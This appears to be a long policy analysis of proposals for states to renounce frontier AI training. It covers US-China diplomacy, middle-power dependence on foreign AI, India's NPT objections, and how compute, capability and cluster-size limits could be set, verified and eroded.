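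Beijing had some reason for suspicion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies so they would have time to slow down safely. His approach would keep China behind, whereas a common ceiling would hold both sides to the same level.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical descriptions of the talks, which are meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The American version uses the term "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The quoted commitments include no limit on training, no inspections and no penalties.

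Even the incident channel needs further work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share with each other. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up. In Stafford and Trager's example, a laggard in that position prefers to race.

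American and Chinese experts also published a joint set of proposals in September, before the summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each contributed recommendations to Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson proposed that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang called for a ban on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline. These rules would limit how armed forces use AI, but both countries could keep training models of any size. Neither government had officially endorsed them.

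The next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen in November, went similarly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said ahead of the meeting that the new talks should let the two countries compare methods for testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a principle that Xi and President Joe Biden endorsed in 2024 for the use of nuclear weapons.

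The two governments remained far apart on chips and international rules. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The MIRI draft would give China easier access to them. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has encouraged other countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build up their own capabilities. If China provides this help without asking for a renunciation pledge, an American offer of access in return for such a pledge becomes less attractive.

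The MIRI plan allows for a slow start, with measures to build trust and share information before any limit on training. The new talks could become such a first step, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. But any government that signed a renunciation pledge in late 2026 would have given up frontier training while both leading states intended to continue.

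## The case against giving up the option to build

A government could give good reasons for refusing to sign a renunciation pledge while the United States and China are still training larger models. If it signed, its economy and armed forces would depend on foreign developers, and it would accept a lower rank than the states that kept building, perhaps permanently. It might also keep its promise while a rival secretly broke the same one.

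### Depending on foreign developers

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) address "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone. They argue that such a country can either buy American or Chinese AI and become dependent, or limit its use of AI and grow weaker than countries that do not. A supplier could copy the data that a dependent country sends to its models, withhold its best systems or end the service. Government use is especially risky because citizens cannot opt out of public services such as the tax office in the way that a company can change its supplier.

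Leicht, who argues that middle powers should import frontier AI, ranks the risks of doing so by severity. The mildest is that the supplier raises its prices or stops offering its full-strength model, as software companies sometimes do. A worse risk is shortage. Running a model for foreign customers takes chips that the supplier could use for training or for customers at home, so it might cut exports, as an oil cartel cuts production. Importers could not prepare by stockpiling AI, as they can with oil. The worst risk is a complete cut-off. Leicht thinks exporters would hesitate to impose one because it would wreck their country's credibility and their companies' business for a long time, but the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models for part of June 2026.

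A renunciation pledge would make all of these risks harder to bear. A country that could train its own model has an alternative when a supplier raises prices, even if it never trains one. Once the country signs the pledge, the supplier knows it no longer has that alternative.

### A joint project as the alternative

Abecassis and colleagues want bridge powers to build frontier models together, and they reject the other ways of getting AI. Foreign suppliers can withdraw closed models. Open-weight models trail the best models by months, and American or Chinese security agencies might stop developers from releasing future ones if they are dangerous enough. Separate national companies duplicate each other's data centres.

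The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so it makes sense for countries to share that cost. Inference costs rise with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These projections extend past growth rates and may be too low. For 2026, they project a training run costing $1.1 billion, but they note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by then.

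Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff. In return they would get licences to use the models, either on equal terms or in proportion to their contributions. The best researchers would work together at a few central sites, and data centres elsewhere could do part of the training over fast networks. Member governments would supervise the project but leave daily decisions to its managers, because long negotiations have slowed earlier international projects.

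The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would provide much of the computing power. According to the memo, five are expected by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. If those chips matched the H100 and all five sites worked as one cluster, they could complete a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a little under five months. Epoch AI's trend implies that the largest run of 2026 will be that size, so the project would start at least a year behind. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the project could not match American or Chinese spending at first, but they hope to make up the difference with better algorithms and a focus on reliability. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money but did not reach it.

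They are also optimistic about staff. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes a French researcher who works in California, whom the project would still have to persuade to move.

Instead of renouncing frontier development, states could secure access by pooling resources in a joint project. A state that makes the pledge gets access as a customer, while a member of the project owns part of the model. Members would still depend on each other, but Abecassis and colleagues expect their differing interests to make it harder for the group to withhold the technology. A strict pledge would rule out the joint project, but a looser one could forbid only national projects and allow a joint one under inspection, which would bring it closer to Belfield's scheme for supervised building.

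The memo argues that countries should start soon, because rising costs and the loss of researchers will make it harder to join the race later. It adds that even if the project fell short, members would gain data centres, trained engineers and good datasets. But a state could have most of those things while respecting a limit on training, so these benefits count against a pledge less than they seem to.

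Leicht doubts that the plan would work because he thinks every country except the United States and China lacks the money, energy, chips and talent. Even the most ambitious middle-power projects, he says, promise only to match the capacity America had a year earlier. He thinks a slowly failing government-backed project is more dangerous than none, because ministers keep waiting for it and may force domestic companies to use its inferior models. Like Davidson, he would rather have middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access, and he wants them to buy from several suppliers. He would also keep a developer somewhat behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback for European allies.

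That advice is nearly compatible with a renunciation pledge. The fallback would be legal if the limit were close to the frontier, but not if it were as low as the one in the MIRI draft.

### Dependence on imported chips

The best reply to the dependence argument is that states without their own chips are already dependent. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that, in practice, every option requires American-made chips, including the joint project. Reducing that dependence would take a separate investment in chipmaking.

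Jitin Prasad, an Indian minister, told parliament in August 2026 that the government wanted "technological sovereignty" across AI but that its computing system relied on chips from abroad. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* reports that the Indian company ZenteiQ trained two new "indigenous" models on Google's cloud chips. If Google or Washington had refused, ZenteiQ would have had to look elsewhere. For such a country, a pledge not to build frontier AI could reduce dependence if it brought guaranteed chip deliveries.

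But chips that a country already owns normally keep running after deliveries stop. The reply is therefore strong for states that own few chips and weaker for a state that owns enough to train a large model, because that state would give up real protection against a cut-off.

### India and "nuclear apartheid"

A pledge by only some states would also divide states into two classes, and India has long objected to the NPT for doing this. *India and NPT after 50 years* (Stimson Center, 2018) describes India's half-century refusal to join a treaty it considers biased in favour of the nuclear "haves". Singh, then a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, set out the argument in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), a few months after India tested nuclear weapons in May that year.

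Singh asked why nuclear weapons should be dangerous in India's hands if they made the five recognised nuclear powers safer. He argued that either every state should give them up or every state had an equal right to security. He added that most of the world had some form of nuclear protection. Japan, South Korea and Australia had an American guarantee, and a nuclear-armed partnership stretched across North America, Europe and Russia. India had fought China in 1962, watched it become a nuclear power in 1964, and sought similar guarantees without success. Singh called this unequal treatment "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He thought the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made it worse by permanently approving the existing arsenals.

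The same complaint would apply to AI. A government that keeps training frontier models because its security requires them cannot easily tell other governments that they don't need them. The NPT at least commits the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, but a pledge binding only the states that are behind might place no comparable obligation on the leaders. It would also write a temporary ranking into law. Leicht observes that the current race reflects decisions countries made about data centres years ago, and under such a pledge a state that chose badly then would have no chance to correct its mistake.

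Critics doubted that fairness was India's real motive. *India doomsday clock*, an essay in the South Asian magazine Himal, argued that India was militarily safer in 1998 than a decade earlier because relations with China and other neighbours had improved, and that the nuclear tests contradicted India's stated view that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, describes a dual strategy in which India built weapons while condemning the regime as discriminatory and calling for disarmament.

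India's later dealings with Washington partly support these critics. India had refused to join the NPT, and as a result American law and the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group ruled out peaceful nuclear trade with it, according to *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide* (Levine, 2015). Then in July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to what the International Herald Tribune's *Good day for India, bad day for non-proliferation* (2005) called virtual membership in the club of recognised nuclear powers, and Congress approved a civil nuclear agreement in 2008. India accepted an exception for itself while the system remained unequal for others. A large state that refused an AI pledge might expect a similar exception if it could wait long enough.

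Setting the same limit for every country would answer the complaint better than making an exception. Singh noted that India was an original party to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which ban those weapons for everyone. This suggests that India objected more to unequal limits than to limits in general. A worldwide cap on training, like the one in the MIRI draft, would largely meet that objection, even if the United States and China were in charge of it.

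Alternatively, the pledge could expire after a set period unless the states that made it renewed it. The NPT's history only modestly supports this idea. Singh wrote that India could have lived without openly building weapons if the world had not formally legitimised them, and he blamed the 1995 extension for closing off that course. But India refused to sign in 1968, when the treaty still had a 25-year term, and first tested a nuclear device in 1974. An expiry date might reassure states willing to accept a temporary division, but it would probably not win over a state that rejects any division. It would also make the pledge worth less to other states, which might then offer less in return.

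### What governments mean by AI sovereignty

Several governments argued in 2026 that they needed more control over AI, usually in the name of sovereignty. In the UK government's April press release, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the technology secretary Liz Kendall warned that nations which fail to master the technology of their age risk losing control of their security and economic future. She called a pause in AI development "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests. *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, made a similar point in September. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the British minister Kanishka Narayan connected this control to democracy, saying that if the state cannot control the technologies a country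 depends on, neither can the people it represents.

These governments often say they want something less than a frontier model. Kendall said sovereignty did not mean acting alone. She wanted Britain to become indispensable in a few areas, so that other countries would need to keep it involved. According to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026), the British government's science advisers feared the country would become merely a "high-value AI customer". Even so, they recommended keeping access to the most advanced foreign systems while developing some capabilities at home, possibly including a publicly governed British model.

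Indian officials put more weight on data. In *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Narendra Modi said AI must not be a monopoly, but he explained "national sovereignty" as the principle that data belongs to those who generate it. S. Krishnan, the top official at India's technology ministry, warned that foreign models could take Indian data out of the country. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reports that he wanted a "judicious mix" of measures to protect India's strategic autonomy. Mint's opinion article *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* says that India does not need its own equivalent of Claude. It argues that the government's tools should run on Indian soil, use Indian data and keep working whatever a foreign government orders.

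A state could meet that standard without training at the frontier. EKA-1, the largest of three models that India unveiled in 2026, has 26 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes six operations per weight per token by a common rule of thumb, so EKA-1 needed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it uses all its weights for every token. That is roughly 1/400 of the compute used to train Grok 4. A limit near the frontier would easily allow such projects, but EKA-1 would slightly exceed the limit in the MIRI draft. The argument from sovereignty is therefore stronger against a low limit than against renunciation itself. Still, a minister who has warned voters about depending on foreign AI would find it awkward to promise never to build the best models at home.

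### Rivals who sign and cheat

A fair agreement could still fail if only some of its members obeyed it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign an AI treaty and break it. Their paper, from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, says American law would make companies in the United States comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not. In their view, China would also gain because it is behind and could catch up while the United States stood still. They put the chance that a treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

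Opponents of giving up the option to build cite two precedents: Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars and the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms control agreements. Dodge and Hochberg add that an honest state can end up without the weapon and also knowing less about it than a state that cheats and keeps working on it.

Later in 2026, Beijing rejected the American developers' calls for slower development, which is odd if China wanted a treaty to slow its rival.

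The argument depends most on what inspectors can detect. Dodge and Hochberg say the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon without any change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing this example.) The example is a good reason not to rely on a treaty about how people use AI, but it has little bearing on a limit on large training runs.

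Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud access. This policy also requires someone to track chips, and they admit that some get past current controls. In February 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Still, an exporter can refuse a sale without entering a rival's territory, which is one advantage over an inspector.

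Detecting violations would not be enough to enforce an AI agreement. As Dodge and Hochberg point out, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Versailles treaty but lacked the will to stop it. Suppliers could stop delivering chips to a violator, but they would lose sales.

If a rival trained a forbidden model, an honest state's loss would depend on how long it took to catch up. Once the breach was discovered, say, a year later, a state that already had very large permitted data centres could train a comparable model within weeks or months, while a state without them would have to build them first. Keeping spare capacity would therefore protect an honest state against cheats, but other states might reasonably suspect that it was preparing to cheat too.

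## Which training runs a pledge would forbid

A renunciation pledge means little until it specifies which training runs it covers, because a government could describe very different compute limits as giving up frontier AI. Training India's EKA-1 model would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but not a limit of 10²⁶. A ban starting at 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any training run on public record, including Grok 4's.

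Drafters could base the limit on the compute a run uses, what the finished model can do, or how many chips an owner connects. They could also forbid certain kinds of research.

### Training compute

Most proposals use a compute threshold. A developer can calculate how much compute a run will use before starting it, and an inspector who knows how many chips worked for how long can roughly check the figure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but they say nobody can confidently predict those before training.

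So far, governments have attached duties to training runs above a compute threshold but have not banned them. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra obligations on its developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), proposals for international agreements generally use lower thresholds. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft treaty used 10²¹ FLOP, and others used 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵.

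Some proposals are much more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four detailed plans that ban training outright above some size. The MIRI draft has the lowest limit. Another plan bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other two require a licence above 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷.

The MIRI draft bans training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models with more than 10²³. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP need approval, and the developer has to show inspectors its code and data. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they expect AI built with current algorithms to become dangerous only above that level, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms. The limit is slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.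 The drafters describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

A run's length depends on how fast each chip works in practice. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 uses an 8-bit number format and reaches half its peak speed, which gives about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. They call this realistic but optimistic. The run times in earlier sections are based on 40% of that speed, which suits the slower 16-bit format. The table below uses the faster speed and assumes that large clusters lose no time to breakdowns or slow connections.

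| Training compute | Where the threshold appears | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft: approval needed | 7 days | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft: ban on further training | 72 days | 28 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft: ban on new training | 2 years | 12 days | 5.6 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act: extra duties | 20 years | 116 days | 2.3 days |
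| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2023 American order: reporting | 198 years | 3.2 years | 23 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Two other plans: ban | 1,980 years | 32 years | 231 days |

A laboratory with 16 chips could train for a week without asking anyone and would need two years to exceed the MIRI limit, while a data centre with 50,000 chips could exceed it in an afternoon. The lower the limit, the less time inspectors have to notice a forbidden run at a large site.

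A pledge also needs rules for counting operations. An 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one, so a developer might argue that it should count as half. The MIRI draft rules out this discount by using either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. Its definition of training covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so developers could not avoid the limit by moving work to a later stage.

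A compute threshold misses improvements that come from better algorithms or from using a finished model differently. It also depends on accurate reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the existing rules it examines rely on developers' own figures, with no independent way to verify them. An agency would need access to data centres to check those figures.

### Measured capability

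A limit on capability would address the danger directly. It would cover a small model made dangerous by a clever algorithm but not a large, harmless one. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a threshold that includes models it expects to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, though it accepts that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce.

Inspectors can test a model only after someone has trained it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because a state might be unable to prove to others that no copies remained. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

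The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a question can significantly alter a model's score, and that testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. They cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model can answer questions about biology and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

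An agency could test only the models it knew about, and a state that trained one secretly would not submit it for testing. Capability tests are therefore more useful for setting a compute threshold than for replacing one. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body could test models trained within the limits and propose new limits if those models were unexpectedly capable.

### Size of the chip cluster

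A pledge could also restrict how much computing power an owner connects in one place. The two plans that ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP also cap processing speed, one at 10¹⁹ operations per second and the other at 10²⁰. These are roughly the peak speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s in the 16-bit format. A cluster running constantly at the lower cap would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at the higher cap about four months.

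Inspectors can check a limit on cluster size before training starts, by counting chips and examining the connections between them. But the limit also restricts harmless work on the same chips. A state that received 100,000 chips as its reward for renouncing frontier AI could not put them all in one data centre under the lower cap. And a limit on cluster size alone would still allow a large training run on a small cluster if the owner let it run for long enough.

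The definition of a cluster therefore matters. The 2023 American order covered clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The MIRI draft sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same job. Owners could keep larger clusters only at monitored sites.

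Even 16 chips may be too many. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It notes that 16 is twice the number the book called clearly safe, though the drafters think 16 is probably still safe for now.

### How a fixed limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If this algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, then three years into a pledge, a training run limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute when the pledge began. That is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4 used. If the factor is six a year, the same run could produce a model that would have taken 216 times as much, which is over 40 per cent of the compute used for Grok 4.

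Limits on cluster size weaken in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the number of chips needed to train a model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar each year. With both changes, the cost of training the same model falls almost fourfold each year. The MIRI draft's 16-chip limit would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years to keep blocking the same models.

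Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of two to six a year. Barnett gives a range of three to 60, based on three studies. Over three years, a given budget would go eight times as far at the lowest of these rates and 216,000 times as far at the highest.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a fixed level of capability from the rise in capability at a fixed level of compute. The second matters more to a state that has promised to stay below a compute limit. The paper's estimates of this rise range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

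*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether algorithmic progress depends mainly on time. Developers' compute budgets grew about fourfold a year while researchers were measuring these gains. The paper estimates that two changes whose benefits depended on the scale of training could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. These were the move to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

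If that result is right, a state limited to small training runs would see smaller gains from new algorithms than the headline figures. A worldwide halt to larger runs might also slow algorithmic progress. But the result is partly extrapolated, and progress could speed up if AI systems do more of the research.

### Forbidding research

The MIRI draft would restrict research to slow this erosion. The restrictions would cover new training methods that make general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute they need. They would also cover ways to spread training across unmonitored sites and improvements in AI chip design and manufacturing. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which members could not fund, teach, publish or host. Research on particular applications, such as medical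 diagnosis, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues think restricting research is necessary because progress can come in sudden jumps, though they acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They cite one estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a compute threshold obsolete with little warning.

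The earlier version of the draft covered any improvement in the efficiency of frontier methods and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later wording exempts more harmless work, but someone has to judge whether an improvement would be "significant" or "dramatic" before anyone has tried it.

Checking compliance with a research ban requires monitoring researchers. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a new approach unnoticed. Barnett adds that states may refuse to open classified research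 programmes to inspectors, and that tracking people would help much less if AI systems could do the research.

There would be legal problems too. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, but the courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

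A research ban makes most sense if the leading states also accept it. If only the states that are behind stopped this research, American and Chinese laboratories would keep finding better algorithms. The states that stopped could use whatever those laboratories published, so the limits on their training runs would still weaken.

### Hard cases

Open-weight models are the most immediate difficulty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. If a pledge set its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and counted only new training, a state could take a model someone else had trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and legally add almost 10²⁴ more. If the pledge also counted the original developer's compute, even the smallest adjustment to that model would violate it.

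The MIRI draft's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training avoids both results. As written, though, it applies to each run separately, so a developer could try several runs just below it. Inspectors could refuse to approve such a series, since every run above 10²² FLOP needs their permission.

A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this among the ways around a compute threshold. The student model's training run may be small even though its teacher took far more compute to train. One of the main rewards for making a pledge is access to foreign frontier models, which would give a state very good teachers. The supplier could forbid distillation in its terms, and inspectors could look for another model's answers in the training data of any run large enough to need approval.

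Some models give better answers without further training when they use more compute for inference on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold regimes it surveys imposes any duty on inference. It concludes that training thresholds help identify powerful models but do not control what happens to them afterwards.

For a renunciation pledge this is partly intentional, because states are supposed to be able to keep using powerful models. It becomes a problem if a permitted model can do something dangerous when given enough compute, or can carry out the AI research that the pledge forbids. Barnett suggests that the inference required might still be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement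 needs to be revisited with each new generation of models.

Developers could also split one run between many sites. Sixty clusters of 16 H100s, working together without losing any speed, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, though slow connections between sites would make it take longer in practice. The MIRI draft treats chips that work on the same job as one cluster wherever they are, so the split would be illegal, but inspectors might not find it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they may have, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. A pledge should also count the whole run when the sites are in different countries, because otherwise two states could each do half.

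Military data centres may be the hardest case politically. Barnett expects some governments will not want them in any tracking system. An AI pledge that copied the NPT's safeguards, which cover only peaceful activities, could leave military sites uninspected. If the pledge also exempted those sites from the limit, a defence ministry could train the frontier model that the state had promised not to build.

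The MIRI draft applies the same limit to military sites but allows less intrusive inspections there, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues admit that treating military sites differently could undermine the agreement if other members thought it unfair.

### Fixed, falling and revised limits

Whether a limit should change over time depends partly on the pledge's purpose. Under a fixed limit, a state could build increasingly capable systems but would fall further behind the leaders. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, a limit equal to the largest run when the pledge began would be 125 times smaller than the largest run three years later. That gap would be enough to keep other states out of the race, but a fixed limit would eventually fail to prevent a particular dangerous capability.

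A falling limit could keep that capability out of reach for longer. To match progress at a factor of three a year, the MIRI draft's ban would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in just over four years. At a factor of six, the drop would take about two and a half years. At 10²² FLOP, the pledge would forbid runs that 16 chips can finish in a week. If progress were slower than expected, the falling limit would also ban harmless research.

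Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection is much less reliable for smaller ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 28 hours to reach 10²⁴. Smaller clusters, which are more likely to escape notice, could therefore break a lower limit quickly.

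Most drafters favour revising the threshold periodically. Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to review it at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggested reviews as often as every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

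The drawback is that a state would not know exactly what it was giving up. The United States and China could agree to lower the limit after other members had signed, and those members would have no vote. The earlier version of the draft gave them more say through a council of 15 states, which included ten elected members and decided by majority if it could not reach consensus. A state might also insist that nobody lower the limit below a set minimum without its consent.

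The most useful evidence for drafters choosing a type of limit would come from regular tests of new models trained with the same amount of compute, especially at the scale the pledge allows. If those models barely improved from year to year, a fixed limit could last. Steady improvement would favour a limit that falls on a schedule, and sudden jumps would favour frequent revision. The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* differ by a factor of 16, which is too much to justify a schedule set years in advance. Periodic revision is therefore the safer choice for now if the pledge is meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, although states would have to accept a limit that others may later tighten.

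## Which states have a capability worth renouncing

A renunciation pledge makes a difference only if the signing state could otherwise train a forbidden model or let someone else train one on its territory. Very few states could do either at the frontier. If the regime sets a low limit, many more states could break it, so which signatures matter depends partly on the limit.

### What a frontier run takes

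If Epoch AI's trend has continued, the largest training run of 2026 takes about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer would need about 480,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, to finish it in five months. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, those chips would draw more than 600 megawatts before cooling. They would cost $15 billion at the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 chips. Abecassis and colleagues projected a lower cost for the leading cluster, $5.7 billion in 2026 and $10.8 billion in 2027. They still think no mid-sized country could keep up alone without putting its economy on something like a war footing, because it would have to keep paying for new models.

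Building frontier AI takes skilled staff as well as money and chips. Abecassis and colleagues say that Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. Meta has since recovered, and when it released Muse Spark in April 2026, the model was within three points of the leader on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. So a developer that falls behind can catch up, at least if it has Meta's budget.

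Reaching last year's frontier takes much less compute. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. It scored 148 on the same index, against 147 for Grok 4, which was six months older. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/86 of its estimate for Grok 4, though it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative.

The table shows how long several groups of chips would need for runs of these sizes if every chip matched an H100, the chips in each row worked as one cluster, and nobody used them for anything else. It leaves out the experiments developers do before a final run.

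| Chips | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | Largest run of 2026, on trend (2.5 × 10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000: Germany's Jupiter supercomputer | 7 days | 1.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 79,000: known clusters in the G7 countries except the US, 2025 | 2 days | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 100,000: one planned EU gigafactory | 40 hours | 5 months | 2 years |
| 1.5 million: Colossus 2 | 3 hours | 10 days | 7 weeks |

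Germany could not train a 2026 frontier model on the Jupiter supercomputer fast enough to be useful, but in theory it could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day.

### Who has the computing power

Abecassis and colleagues credit the United States with about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China with 15 per cent and the European Union with 5 per cent. The American and Chinese shares come from Epoch AI's count of known clusters in May 2025. That count misses most of the world's chips. It implies a total of roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global capacity at 17.1 million.

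China's computing power is especially hard to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for known Chinese clusters as lower bounds. The 2025 count gave China 231,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million by two separate methods. That estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and ChinaTalk is confident only that it is within a factor of ten.

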